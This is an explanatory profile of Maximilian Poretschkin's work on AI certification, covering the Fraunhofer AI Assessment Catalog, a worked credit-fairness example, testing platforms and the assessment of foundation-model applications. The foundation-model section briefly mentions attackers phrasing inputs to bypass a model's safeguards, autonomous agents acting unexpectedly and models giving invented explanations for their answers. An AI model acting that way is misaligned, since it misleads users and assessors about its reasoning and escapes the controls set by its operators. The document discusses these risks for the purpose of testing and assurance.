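# Maximilian Poretschkin on AI assessment, certification and European standards

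## Who Poretschkin is and why he wants AI systems tested

Maximilian Poretschkin is a physicist by training who works on how an outsider can check whether an AI system is good enough for its job. He heads the department for AI assurance and assessments at the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS) in Sankt Augustin, near Bonn. He is the first-named author of the AI Assessment Catalog, a 2021 guideline for examining AI applications, and he leads the testing and certification group of Germany's AI standardization roadmap. In this field, an "AI application" means the learned model, the software around it and the use its provider intends.

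Poretschkin studied physics in Bonn and Amsterdam and took a doctorate in mathematical physics. In 2015 he received the University of Bonn's award for the best dissertation, according to his conference profile, Researchr's *Maximilian Poretschkin*. He then held a postdoctoral post at the University of Pennsylvania and worked for the consulting firm Bain & Company. He joined Fraunhofer IAIS in 2018, according to his Lamarr Institute biography, *Maximilian Poretschkin*. The Fraunhofer IAIS press release *Künstliche Intelligenz vertrauenswürdig und zuverlässig gestalten* (February 2025) gives his time there as six years, which would put his start at about 2019. The release announced Fraunhofer IAIS's new sixth department, which he had built up and now leads.

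Fraunhofer is a German organisation for applied research with 76 institutes, nearly 32,000 staff and a yearly budget of €3.4 billion, of which €3.0 billion is contract research. Poretschkin's department earns money from the subject he writes about. The services in Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments* include assessments that end in a "scientific evaluation report", help with the EU AI Act, training courses and the automation of test laboratories. An older flyer, Fraunhofer IAIS's *AI Trustworthiness Check*, offers companies an independent review of an AI application before they introduce it, and lists Poretschkin as the contact. These services don't make his arguments wrong, but they do give Fraunhofer IAIS a commercial interest when it describes the catalog as a kind of gold standard in Germany.

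### The vocabulary, with a kettle

Suppose a standard, meaning a published document of agreed requirements, requires an electric kettle to switch itself off within thirty seconds of the water boiling. An engineer who fills the kettle, boils it and times how long it then takes to switch off is testing, which means determining one characteristic by a set procedure. Conformity assessment is the wider job of demonstrating that the kettle meets the stated requirements, though the result may be that it doesn't.

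Who does the checking matters as much as what they check. *Management System Support for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Mock, Schmitz and colleagues, 2021), a study that Poretschkin co-wrote and Microsoft sponsored, takes its definitions from the international standard ISO/IEC 17000. A manufacturer that examines its own kettle and vouches for it makes a declaration. Certification has to come from a body that neither supplies the kettle nor has a user's interest in it. A hotel chain that checks kettles before it buys a thousand of them falls between the two, and the standard has no special word for its conclusion. In accreditation, an authoritative body confirms that the certifier itself is competent and impartial.

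A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, a manufacturer who follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In *Die Europäische KI-Verordnung*, an article for German actuaries, Poretschkin (2025) describes the same mechanism for the AI Act, whose harmonised standards were still being prepared when he wrote.

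A certificate covers only the stated requirements, so a certified kettle may still pour badly. Under the ISO definition, a certificate also carries no legal guarantee of its own. Poretschkin's own department offers both to build safeguards into a client's AI system and to assess AI systems. If it did both for the same client, its assessment would hardly count as independent under the ISO definition of a third party.

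### Why learned behaviour defeats ordinary software checks

Poretschkin argues that AI applications need a new kind of testing because they lack two properties that make kettles easy to certify. A standard can specify what matters about a kettle in numbers, and a kettle sold next month will behave like the one tested in the laboratory.

Poretschkin set out his reasons in *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?*, an article for the Lamarr Institute written while the AI Act was still a draft. He writes that AI is taking on responsible tasks in driver assistance, medical imaging, insurance and credit decisions, and that people will accept it there only if they can trust it. He holds that independent evaluation has proven to be a reliable way to build that trust. His support for this comes from older fields such as IT security, and he offers no evidence from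 AI itself. Trust is also a slightly awkward goal for a tester, since a badly designed certification seal could raise it without making anything safer.

His technical argument is stronger. Programmers usually build conventional software in modules, so a tester can check each module against its specification and combine the results into a statement about the whole program. A neural network is a model whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters fitted to large amounts of data. No single group of parameters has its own specification, so the tester has to examine the network as a whole.

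A driving system's camera can deliver a practically unlimited variety of images, and nobody can say what fraction of them a test set represents. *Trustworthy Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Cremers, Englander et al., 2019), a white paper that Poretschkin co-wrote, gives two examples of faults that testing can miss. Inconspicuous stickers on traffic signs completely confused an automatic sign recognition system. Another system seemed to recognise horses in a picture database but had actually learned to detect a watermark on the photographs. The horse detector would have passed an ordinary accuracy test as long as the test pictures carried the same watermark.

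Poretschkin notes that for certain network designs and restricted sets of inputs, one can prove mathematically that the outputs stay within limits. *The why and how of trustworthy AI*, a 2022 paper by Schmitz, Akila, Poretschkin and colleagues, compared this with construction, where an engineer can show by calculation that a building will stand, short of a huge earthquake. It described the equivalent methods for AI as promising but not yet advanced enough for practical applications.

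Some applications also change over time because they go on learning in use. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, another of the white paper's examples, picked up numerous racist phrases from its users within a day. Even a model with fixed parameters can go wrong when conditions change. A credit model trained on applicants from good years will assess different applicants in a recession, and its old test results will be a poor guide to how it performs on them. Poretschkin concludes that AI systems need continuous testing during operation. In 2021, Mock and colleagues found no settled view on how long a test result stays valid or what should trigger a new assessment.

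Opaque models, endless inputs and shifting conditions make testing urgent, but they also make any single test weak. Poretschkin treats this as a research problem, and in the meantime he favours systematic testing over none. In a 2024 Fraunhofer IAIS announcement for the Hannover trade fair, he gave a more practical reason for testing. He said that companies were asking for help in moving AI prototypes into series production, and that only systematic tests would expose weaknesses the prototypes had not shown.

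### Testing the process or testing the product

Poretschkin applies two kinds of test from IT security to AI. A process test examines how an organisation develops and runs its AI applications. A product test examines a single application, either by measuring what it does or by showing through a structured risk analysis that the provider has dealt with the significant risks.

If a bank uses a model to score loan applicants, a process auditor asks who is responsible for the quality of the data, who reviews the model and how often, and what happens when a rejected applicant complains. A product tester runs the model on a sample of applicants and compares, for example, the approval rates of men and women with the same finances.

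Poretschkin states openly that process testing assumes good processes lead to good AI applications. They often do, but a bank can follow every procedure and still put a poor model into service, and an auditor who never ran the model would not notice. Mock and colleagues, working from a draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, therefore call a certified management system helpful but "not sufficient" for assuring the AI system itself. The finished standard, published in December 2023, has the same limit because it sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* concludes from this that certification to the standard does not automatically mean compliance with the AI Act.

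*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts this organisational focus with the Fraunhofer catalog, which has criteria for the technical properties of a single application.

The testing company TÜV Austria makes the point more strongly. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), which presents the company's approach, makes three things central to any assessment: a definition of the range of cases the system will meet, minimum performance levels that depend on the risk, and a test of the final model on independent random samples. TÜV Austria sells a certificate of this kind, so it too has an interest, but the statistics are sound. If a model makes no errors on *n* cases drawn independently at random, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Three thousand cases without an error therefore support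 a claim of fewer than about one error in a thousand.

The claim holds only while the cases the system meets in use resemble those in the sample. Someone can define the range of cases for a machine that sorts screws under constant light. Mock and colleagues point out that doing so precisely is usually impossible for a car in city traffic, which makes the first of TÜV Austria's steps hard to carry out. They also describe a technical assessment as a "snapshot", which provides little information about a system that keeps learning unless its provider keeps monitoring it.

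A product test also cannot determine what the bank should aim for. Schmitz and colleagues reported that researchers had proposed more than 20 measures of fairness, and that no official body had stated which to use for a given purpose or what values were acceptable. If a fairer model predicts defaults less accurately, the bank has to decide how much accuracy to give up. A process auditor can at least check that someone made that decision and is accountable for it.

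Poretschkin and his co-authors therefore want both management systems and products tested. Certifying a management system is easier but reveals less about the product. Such certification has a long history, with more than a million certificates for quality management alone, and auditors can adapt those routines to AI. For products, Schmitz and colleagues found plenty of testing tools but a gap between what the tools measure and what would count as adequate control of a risk.

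### The 2019 white paper

Work on product criteria had begun three years earlier, in May 2019, when Fraunhofer IAIS and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security announced a public project to develop a catalog that technical inspection bodies could use to judge AI applications. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia backed the plan through KI.NRW, an AI platform whose office Fraunhofer IAIS runs. Industrial policy was part of the project from the start. The state's economics minister, Andreas Pinkwart, said in Fraunhofer IAIS's *Kompetenzplattform KI.NRW entwickelt mit Beteiligung des BSI einen Prüfkatalog* (2019) that he hoped certification would secure a quality mark for German AI.

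The white paper followed in July. Its 13 authors are listed alphabetically, starting with the computer scientist Armin Cremers. Nine came from Fraunhofer IAIS and three from the University of Bonn, including the philosopher Markus Gabriel. The other was Frauke Rostalski, a law professor at the University of Cologne. Poretschkin led the project with Rostalski and Jan Voosholz of Bonn.

The authors wanted inspectors to check whether an application is lawful and ethically acceptable as well as technically reliable. They derived six "audit areas" from that aim and defined them so that, as far as possible, individual specialists could evaluate them. All six fall under the overarching question of whether the application respects social values and laws.

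In April of the same year the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI had published its own ethics guidelines, with seven requirements. Most of the two lists match:

| Audit area | What the inspector asks | Closest requirement of the expert group |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and control | Can people use the AI effectively and on their own terms? | Human agency and oversight |
| Fairness | Does it treat everyone concerned fairly? | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
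| Transparency | Can people understand how it works and decides? | Transparency |
| Reliability | Does it work dependably and withstand disturbance? | Technical robustness and safety |
| Security | Does it have protection against attacks, accidents and errors? | Technical robustness and safety |
| Data protection | Does it protect privacy and other sensitive information? | Privacy and data governance |
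| No separate area | | Societal and environmental well-being |
| No separate area | | Accountability |

Whether a faulty or hostile input is a matter of reliability or security depends on whether the learned component handles it or the surrounding software has to. For the two requirements without an area of their own, the white paper mentions the environment and legal responsibility only as general concerns. Schmitz and colleagues later gave a reason for leaving sustainability out of a product assessment: a model's environmental impact depends partly on where its electricity comes from, which cannot be determined by examining the model.

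Cremers and colleagues considered the expert group's recommendations too general for certification and set out to be more specific, which they were in places. They ask developers to identify the groups that need protection and then choose a measurable definition of fairness. Group fairness requires comparable results across groups, such as similar hit rates, while individual fairness requires the same treatment for the same kind of person. The paper allows exceptions to transparency where competing interests, such as trade secrets, weigh more heavily. It permits access to personal data only with the owner's consent, even though consent is just one of several legal grounds in the EU's data protection regulation.

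The white paper gives no thresholds and no test procedure that would lead two inspectors to the same verdict on the same application. The authors left these to the catalog, and they expected even its first version to restrict its scope in places, such as for systems that keep learning in operation and for the control of critical security applications. They also had yet to compare their aims with existing standards and laws.

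Ethics poses a harder problem because a certificate must give a yes or a no, and Poretschkin and his co-authors reject the idea that ethics can do so for every case. They also expect moral views to change. They therefore propose judging each application in its own context, settling conflicts between the areas by the legal principle of proportionality, and continuing to revise the catalog. This is reasonable, but it leaves a good deal to the inspector's judgement, and two careful inspectors could weigh the same conflict differently.

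The timetable was also optimistic. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's July 2019 press release, *White paper*, the first version of the catalog would appear by the beginning of 2020 and certification would then begin. The German edition came out in July 2021, and the English edition, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* by Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, followed in 2023.

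## The AI Assessment Catalog: how it works and where it falls short

The catalog turns the white paper's six audit areas, now called dimensions, into a procedure of about 160 pages. Poretschkin and colleagues wrote it for developers who want to build trustworthy AI applications and for assessors who have to judge them. In the first, top-down phase, the assessor works out what could go wrong with the particular application and turns each risk into a criterion that someone can check. In the second, bottom-up phase, the assessor gathers evidence that the application meets those criteria and builds it into a structured argument, which Poretschkin and colleagues call a "safeguarding argumentation" and safety engineers call an assurance case.

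### Top-down: from the application to the criteria

An assessment starts with the AI profile, a short description of what the application does, what its inputs and outputs are, where the provider intends to use it, where it should not be used, and whether it continues to learn during operation.

The profile also has to define the boundary of the application. Poretschkin and colleagues separate the learned model from the AI component, which is the model plus the steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. The embedding is the ordinary software that connects the component to the outside world. In a self-driving car with a pedestrian detector, the application includes the software that checks the detector's outputs for consistency, but not the software that plans the route. The method assumes one AI component per application. An assessor can examine several components separately,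 but the catalog doesn't cover how they interact. That gap matters more now than in 2021, because many products pass work between several models.

Next, the assessor gives each dimension a protection requirement of low, medium or high, depending on the damage a failure could cause. The idea comes from IT-Grundschutz, the baseline IT security method of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). For autonomy and control, the requirement is low for an application that recognises bird calls and high for one that alters carers' voices so that patients with dementia believe they are talking to a relative.

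A low rating ends the examination of that dimension, so a mistakenly low rating can leave serious risks unexamined. The catalog lists personalised advertising as an example of a low protection requirement for fairness, which is questionable because an advertising system can steer job or housing offers away from a group of people. The written definition of "low" would probably exclude such a system, since it rules out outputs that affect what people can do, but an assessor who relied on the example alone would miss the problem.

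Reliability can never rate low. A low rating would mean that wrong outputs do almost no harm, even to the provider's earnings or reputation. Poretschkin and colleagues reason that a random generator could then do the job equally well, so an assessment would be pointless. They add that an application has to work tolerably before questions about its other qualities make sense. The argument depends on counting the provider's own losses. A music recommender that chooses badly injures nobody, but it drives customers away, which is arguably enough for a medium rating. For fairness and autonomy, the rating depends on how people are affected, and the company's losses hardly count.

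For every dimension with a medium or high rating, the assessor goes through the risk areas one by one. There are 19 in all:

| Dimension | Risk areas |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Fairness; control of dynamics |
| Autonomy and control | Division of tasks between people and the application; informing and empowering people |
| Transparency | Transparency for users and affected persons; transparency for experts; auditability; control of dynamics |
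| Reliability | Standard cases; robustness to disturbed inputs; intercepting inputs the model cannot handle; uncertainty estimation; control of dynamics |
| Safety and security | Functional safety; integrity and availability; control of dynamics |
| Data protection | Personal data; business-relevant information; control of dynamics |

"Control of dynamics" covers problems caused by changes after the assessment. In model drift, a model that keeps learning gets worse, as Microsoft's Tay did. In concept drift, the conditions around the model change, for example when a new law forbids insurers to charge men and women different premiums. The assessor looks at how often the provider plans to retest the application, how large a deviation triggers a correction, and who watches for outside changes. Before launch, the assessor can only judge whether the plan would be sufficient, so an application can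 pass before anyone has carried out any of these checks. A later assessment during operation should verify that they happen.

Within each risk area, the assessor lists the threats, estimates the damage and sets an objective for how much remaining risk is acceptable. An error by handwriting recognition software, for example, matters much more when the software verifies signatures on contracts than when it only suggests how to complete a word. A criterion then makes the objective checkable, preferably through a metric with a target interval, the range of values that counts as good enough. If no metric fits, the criterion can be qualitative. Poretschkin and colleagues warn that their lists of risks are incomplete and that developers and assessors remain responsible for finding others.

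### Bottom-up: from the evidence to a verdict

The catalog sorts possible measures by where they apply: the data, the AI component, the embedding, or the operation of the finished application. To make an application fairer, for example, a developer can give some training examples more weight, change what the model optimises during training, correct its outputs afterwards, or monitor its decisions in use. Developers don't have to take every measure, but they must explain why if they omit certain ones, such as fair pre-processing of the data.

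Each measure requires evidence in the form of documentation, a test report, a process description, or some combination of these. A test report has to describe the test data and set-up as well as the results. Much of this material comes from the developer. The assessor can check it for plausibility and completeness or run separate tests, which the authors believe provide more assurance. Two assessments under the same catalog can therefore involve quite different amounts of independent checking.

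The verdict then builds up in three steps. For each risk area, the assessor compares the evidence with the criteria and records every shortfall, none of which means automatic failure. For each dimension, the assessor combines the shortfalls and judges the remaining risk to be negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable. The last step looks across the dimensions:

- If any dimension with a medium or high protection requirement has an unacceptable risk, the assessor must not call the application trustworthy.
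- If the risks are negligible in all of those dimensions, the application counts as trustworthy.
- If some risks are non-negligible but acceptable, the application can pass only if the provider plausibly shows that they are unavoidable because of a conflict between objectives, and explains which objective came first and why.

Under the last rule, a provider can't excuse a gap merely because closing it would be expensive. The rule is meant for conflicts such as when greater transparency would help attackers. The AI Assessment Catalog also calls for someone inside the organisation that operates the application to confirm the outcome and take responsibility for the remaining risk.

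### Why the catalog sets no universal thresholds

This leaves open how well an AI system must perform. Poretschkin and colleagues explain the difficulty with an example from Germany's AI standardization roadmap. The BLEU score compares a machine translation with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is a perfect match. The roadmap recommends a score of at least 35 for translating social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. Applying the 45 threshold to both would reject tools that are good enough for social media, while applying 35 to both would approve tools too poor for medical letters.

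Translation is also an easy case because it has a commonly used metric. But a translation that drops the word "not" from a medical letter can match the human version almost everywhere and still be dangerous. The authors recommend using as many performance metrics as possible, so that developers don't tune a model to a single one. For fairness, there is no agreement on which metric to use.

### A worked example: an invented credit model

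In an invented example, a bank's model judges 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. Group A has 600 creditworthy applicants, and the model approves 540 of them plus 60 others. Group B has 450 creditworthy applicants, and the model approves 405 of them plus 45 others.

| Measure, with the catalog's name for equality on it | Group A | Group B | Group B with 600 approvals, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
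| All applicants approved (statistical parity) | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| Creditworthy applicants approved (equal opportunity) | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Approved applicants who are creditworthy (predictive parity) | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Uncreditworthy applicants approved (predictive equality) | 15% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct decisions (overall accuracy equality) | 88% | 91% | 85% |

Whether the model counts as fair depends on the metric. It fails statistical parity because approval rates differ by 15 percentage points between the groups, but it meets equal opportunity because a creditworthy applicant in either group has a 90 per cent chance of approval.

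The bank can't remove this conflict by tuning the model. A group's approval rate equals its share of creditworthy applicants, times the share of those applicants whom the model approves, divided by the share of approved applicants who are creditworthy. For Group B that is 0.45 × 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 45 per cent. As long as both 90 per cent figures hold in both groups, each group's approval rate equals its share of creditworthy applicants, and these shares differ by 15 points.

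Suppose the bank closes the gap by raising approvals in Group B to 600. The group has only 450 creditworthy applicants, so at least 150 approvals must be wrong, and accuracy falls from 91 per cent to 85 per cent at best. If the bank instead cut Group A's approvals to 450, it would refuse at least 150 creditworthy people, and accuracy would also be 85 per cent at best.

These accuracy figures are calculated as if the bank's records correctly showed who is creditworthy. If past lending treated Group B badly, for instance by charging its members higher interest and so causing more defaults, the records reflect that unfairness. Part of the loss of accuracy might then be an artefact of the records. Poretschkin and colleagues acknowledge the problem when they note that statistical parity conflicts with perfect prediction on an "unfair" data set.

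The catalog lists automated credit lending as having a high protection requirement for both fairness and reliability, so the bank can't skip either dimension. As in the white paper, the bank has to identify the groups at risk and choose a measure of fairness. The catalog also requires it to write down which kinds of unequal treatment are justified in this setting. The catalog lists 19 definitions of fairness, and a bank that uses none of them must say why. The bank also has to set a target interval, justify it in detail and explain how it handles conflicting definitions.

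If the bank chooses equal opportunity and tolerates a gap of five points, the model meets the criterion because its gap is zero. If the bank chooses statistical parity with the same tolerance, the model misses the target by ten points and the bank has to record the shortfall. In the final step, the bank can argue that closing the gap would reduce accuracy too much, and the assessor may accept this and still call the model trustworthy.

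This gives banks an incentive to pick the more convenient metric, because they then have less to explain at the end. The safeguard is the written justification of the metric, which comes earlier. The catalog puts criteria before measures and tests, but a bank with a finished model already knows its results and can choose a metric that suits them. An attentive assessor would ask why statistical parity is missing, but others might not.

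### What the flexibility costs

Like the white paper, the catalog allows two inspectors to disagree. Both could accept every figure for this credit model and still reach opposite verdicts. The catalog requires them to write down their reasons, so a third person can see where they disagree, but it has no rule for deciding who is right. In his foreword, Andreas Pinkwart wrote that the catalog would enable "reproducible" assessment procedures, but it does not ensure that verdicts are reproducible.

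This flexibility is meant to let one method cover the whole range of AI applications, since any fixed minimum would be too lax for some and too strict for others. The AI Assessment Catalog also argues that nobody can list all the threats and remedies in advance, because both keep developing. It cites as precedents IT-Grundschutz and the Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing the security of IT products. Both derive requirements from a risk analysis of each case.

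These are good reasons to leave the numbers open in a general guideline, but they are weaker for a certificate, because customers will assume that all certified products met similar requirements. The translation example suggests that experts can agree on thresholds for one use at a time, as the roadmap did for social media posts and medical letters. The catalog's procedure would work just as well with thresholds supplied from outside the catalog.

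The BSI's own AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4) has a narrower scope. Published in February 2021, it extends the BSI's existing criteria for auditing cloud services. According to Poretschkin and colleagues, AIC4 covers the whole life cycle of an AI service and addresses robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, explainability and bias. That list omits autonomy and control, which is one of the catalog's dimensions. But auditors who already examine cloud services can add AIC4 to their routine, whereas the catalog starts with a new analysis of each application.

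The catalog's authors object mainly that AIC4 neither specifies the requirements for AI-specific risks nor explains how to tell whether a given system meets them. Their catalog is an alternative to AIC4, and part of the objection applies to it too, since it also leaves the values open. It does, however, add a procedure for working them out. The science news service idw reported that Mock and colleagues also used the catalog's structure to compare AIC4 with the EU's guidelines and a draft management standard, a use that doesn't require thresholds.

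### What happened when others used it

Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, called the catalog the most comprehensive guideline for trustworthy AI they knew of, but thought its size could make it "cumbersome" for practitioners. Because the catalog is arranged by dimension, a developer who wants to know everything it requires of the data has to look through all six dimensions. Brajovic and colleagues instead propose four documents that follow the order of development, one each for the use case, the data, the model and its operation. Several of them work at other Fraunhofer institutes, so they are not rivals or complete outsiders.

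*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) applies the catalog to RIOT, an art installation with a film whose plot changes with the viewer's facial expression. The group is based in Graz, Austria, and has no evident tie to Fraunhofer. They rated four dimensions medium and examined two of them, reliability and fairness. The installation failed the assessment, though they judged that its reliability could be certified after better testing and documentation. For fairness, they found no metrics and no definition of the groups at risk.

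Autischer and colleagues praised the catalog's thoroughness and its clear distinction between model, application and surrounding software. They also found it slow to use, with near-duplicate questions and too little guidance on answering. Their sharpest criticism was that it concentrates on documentation and never deals directly with code.

Their follow-up, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, shows why that matters. Because the original software was no longer in development, the group rebuilt the model and tested it. The rebuilt model was right about 54 per cent of the time, but its average confidence was only about 27 per cent. A model that rated all four emotions equally likely would have a confidence of 25 per cent. The accuracy figures in the documents had not revealed this problem. The catalog does have a risk area for uncertainty estimation, so the fault lies partly in how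 the first assessment applied it. Still, an assessor who only reads documents depends on what the developer thought to measure.

The group then improved the model with more varied data and labels for age, gender and race, which the fairness questions had shown to be missing. Accuracy rose to 68 per cent, above the 60 per cent minimum for the assessment, and the group concluded that the system satisfied the catalog on both dimensions. But accuracy was only 45.61 per cent for people over 70. The group did not fix this because it could not find more training data and because elderly people were not the installation's main audience. It said the problem would have to be fixed before the system could be certified for other uses.

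That may be reasonable for an art installation, but it meets the catalog's final rule only if the remaining risk is negligible. A shortage of training data couldn't justify a greater risk, because it is not a conflict between objectives. The group never reached a complete verdict because it lacked time to assess the other dimensions with a medium rating. It was also assessing its own system. The trial supports using the catalog to improve a model, but it provides much less evidence about whether independent assessors would agree.

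Evidence of wider use comes mainly from Fraunhofer. The Fraunhofer IAIS (2025) press release on its new department is the source of both the "gold standard" label and the claim that numerous companies already use the catalog to test AI systems. Pinkwart's foreword mentions successful pilot assessments with companies but names none. The testing tools in Fraunhofer's *Designing Trustworthy and Transparent AI Systems Using Assessment Tools* (2023) take their criteria from the catalog, and the publicly funded MISSION KI initiative builds on it. However, Fraunhofer IAIS is involved in both.

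The Graz trials show that people outside the institute can work with the catalog. Brajovic and colleagues also report that it came up, alongside the draft AI Act, in their discussions with organisations working on AI standards. This is decent evidence of its reputation among specialists, but it doesn't show how many companies have completed an assessment or how many applications have failed one.

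## From catalog to tests: ZERTIFIZIERTE KI, foundation models and MISSION KI

The catalog sets out what evidence an assessor should ask for, and much of Poretschkin's later work is about how to produce that evidence. A good part of that work belongs to ZERTIFIZIERTE KI ("certified AI"), a project that aims to develop and standardise criteria, methods and tools for testing AI systems. Fraunhofer IAIS leads the project under the KI.NRW platform, with funding from North Rhine-Westphalia's economics ministry.

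Poretschkin co-wrote three white papers for it, on testing tools (2023), on applications built on foundation models (2024) and on developing and running trustworthy AI systems (2026). None of them reports a certificate for an AI application, although the original 2019 plan was to start certification in 2020. According to the 2024 paper, certified applications were still to come, and the AI Act was expected to bring them about. The 2026 paper includes a detailed case study of how one company develops AI, but no assessment of a finished product for a certificate.

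### How a test platform works

Fraunhofer IAIS's 2023 white paper *KI-Anwendungen systematisch prüfen und absichern* proposes three levels of assessment. At Level 1, the assessor reviews documents, for example with the catalog. At Level 2, a qualified tester also runs technical tests. Level 3 adds a formalised assurance case that covers all the AI risks. Poretschkin and his three co-authors note that researchers have yet to establish such cases for every kind of model.

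This ranking places a review of paperwork as the weakest kind of assessment, which agrees with the point the Graz group later made about documents. The ranking would also matter for any future certificate, because a buyer who saw only the word "certified" couldn't tell whether anyone had run the model.

Level 2 needs tools, and testers currently use many separate ones whose results are hard to compare. Suppose a developer changes a model and its score rises from 91 to 93 per cent. The rise means little if the test pictures or the scoring code changed as well. The white paper addresses this with a platform that keeps numbered versions of the models, the data and the testing tools. A tester picks one of each and joins them into a "test workflow", a diagram that specifies which component passes data to which. The platform recreates the software environment, runs the workflow, logs the run and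 stores the results. Another tester can later load the same versions and repeat the test. A company that wants full control can run the platform on its own computers.

One tool on the platform, AIBench, compares models over several runs and applies statistical tests to the differences, because a single run can favour a model by luck.

All this lets a second assessor check the first one's numbers, which is a real improvement over a folder of documents. But two assessors who agree that a model scores 93 per cent can still disagree about whether that is enough. Fraunhofer IAIS leaves the passing score to future standards and also recommends approval criteria for the testing tools.

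### From a test picture to a finding

The platform's fuzzing tool searches for inputs that make a model fail. To test a detector meant to find pedestrians in street photographs, for example, the tool picks a photograph from the test data and randomly alters it in a way that suits the application, perhaps by darkening it. If the detector misses the pedestrian in the altered photograph, the tool adds that photograph to the test collection.

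When the detector succeeds, the tool still keeps the picture if it raised a measure of coverage, for instance by strongly activating parts of the network that earlier tests had not. The loop continues until the test budget runs out or a critical error appears.

The alterations have to leave the right answer intact. If the tool darkens a photograph until nobody could see the pedestrian, failing to detect the pedestrian isn't a fault in the network. Poretschkin and his co-authors also suggest that coverage can indicate when a test is complete enough. That seems optimistic, because coverage measures activity inside the network, and a set of pictures could activate all of it without showing anyone in a wheelchair.

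To explain why a model fails on certain pictures, an analyst can load the results into ScrutinAI, a visual tool, look for patterns, form a hypothesis about what the failures share and then examine that subset more closely. Another tool, RuleCreator, searches tabular data for such patterns and expresses them as if-then rules. In the white paper's example, a speech system fails to understand a sentence if the speaker is male and has a Frisian accent. A developer can then collect more recordings of men with that accent.

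An average score would hide this kind of weakness. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 cars, of which 50 are orange (another example adapted from the white paper). The model detects 98 per cent of the other cars (931 of 950) but only 60 per cent of the orange ones (30 of 50). Its overall score is still 96 per cent.

Small groups are also hard to test well. Even if the model had found all 50 orange cars, the 3/*n* rule of thumb would only support the claim that it misses fewer than about 6 per cent of orange cars in general. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would require the model to find all of about 300 orange cars, and someone has to record the colour of every car in the data. Testers therefore often use computer-generated pictures, for which they know every property in advance. The result then applies to real cars only if the model reacts to them as it does to generated ones.

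### Applications built on foundation models

The catalog dates from a time when developers usually trained a model for one task. A foundation model is trained on broad data, and developers can build many different applications on it, sometimes just by writing instructions. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) adapts the catalog to such applications. Poretschkin is the last of its nine authors.

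They argue that one can show trustworthiness only for a particular application, not for a foundation model in general. They compare this with programming. A team that uses code written by a foundation model doesn't have to trust the model, because the team can test the finished program against its specification.

Part of the argument is that harm depends on use. The same person detector could switch on a porch light or help to run a driverless regional train, and an error rate that is acceptable for the porch light could be fatal on the train. The use also determines how to settle trade-offs, such as how much accuracy to give up for fairness. Finally, a foundation model has an open-ended number of tasks, so no collection of evidence could show that it "can do everything".

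One of the white paper's examples is software that sorts job applications and extracts information from them. Under the paper's procedure, the developer first defines the task and the permitted inputs, then analyzes the risks. The software should treat groups of applicants fairly, keep their data from outsiders and not invent a qualification when an application mentions none. The developer sets a measurable target for each risk and only then chooses a foundation model.

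At this point the developer tests the model itself, mainly with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Different benchmarks measure correctness, bias or the tendency to produce toxic text. They help the developer choose between models, but they don't show that the chosen model will work in the application. Mock and colleagues point out that a model that summarises general texts well may do worse on legal texts or tenders, where even a person would need specialist knowledge to see what matters. The finished application therefore needs its own test cases, even if the developer did no training.

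Defining the permitted inputs is the weak point. This is already a problem for images, where a developer must decide whether a hand at the edge of the frame counts as a person, and it is worse for language. Few commercial products have limits as clear as those in the white paper's example of a language task, in which the model reads a description of at most two coin flips and must say which side is up.

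The authors also suggest combining the measures into a weighted sum when aims conflict. If someone used this sum for the final verdict, a high score for accuracy might make up for a serious leak of applicants' data, which could undermine the catalog. It is safer to use the sum only to choose between versions that already meet every minimum target.

An assessor usually can't see the foundation model's training data, but can still read the provider's documentation, compare benchmark results and test the finished application on cases that represent its real use. For the recruitment software, the assessor could submit pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Foundation models can also generate further test cases.

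Assessors cannot answer some questions without the training data. If a public benchmark was in that data, the model's score on it will be too high, and the assessor may be unable to tell. New, unpublished test cases largely avoid this problem. Asking the model to explain its answers is of limited use because, as Mock and colleagues warn, the explanations may also be invented.

### What an application test leaves out

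The white paper sorts the new risks into the catalog's six dimensions, and an assessor can look for several of them by testing a single application. Users may trust a wrong answer because the model sounds confident, or become emotionally dependent on the model. An attacker may phrase an input so that it bypasses the model's safeguards. An "autonomous agent", which can call other software and take actions such as sending an email, may behave in unexpected ways.

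The method doesn't cover what the same model can do in other applications. Suppose an insurer's chatbot runs on a model that can also write malicious code. The assessor can check whether customers can get the chatbot to write such code, and the insurer can block it. Neither step stops a criminal from using the model through another service. The white paper lists malicious code, deepfakes and personalised fraud as risks, but its procedure starts from an application's intended purpose, and people who build tools for fraud don't submit them for assessment.

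The argument that nobody can assess a foundation model in general is much weaker for dangerous capabilities. No test can show that a model does everything well, but a tester can check whether it is able to do one particular dangerous thing, such as break into a practice network, without specifying an application. A single success shows that it can. Repeated failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because better instructions might have worked, but it is still useful.

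Mock and colleagues accept that the trustworthiness of the model itself is a separate question. They think answering it will take pressure from regulators or customers, because the providers have so much market power. The AI Act puts separate duties on these providers, but the white paper's method is for the companies that build on their models.

In its only sentence on extinction risk, the paper calls upheaval in the world of work and deliberate misinformation "more concrete" than the "risk of extinction from AI". The paper has nine authors and gives no argument for this claim, so it is weak evidence of Poretschkin's own view. None of the three white papers includes a statement on such risks from him alone.

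### Checks during development and after launch

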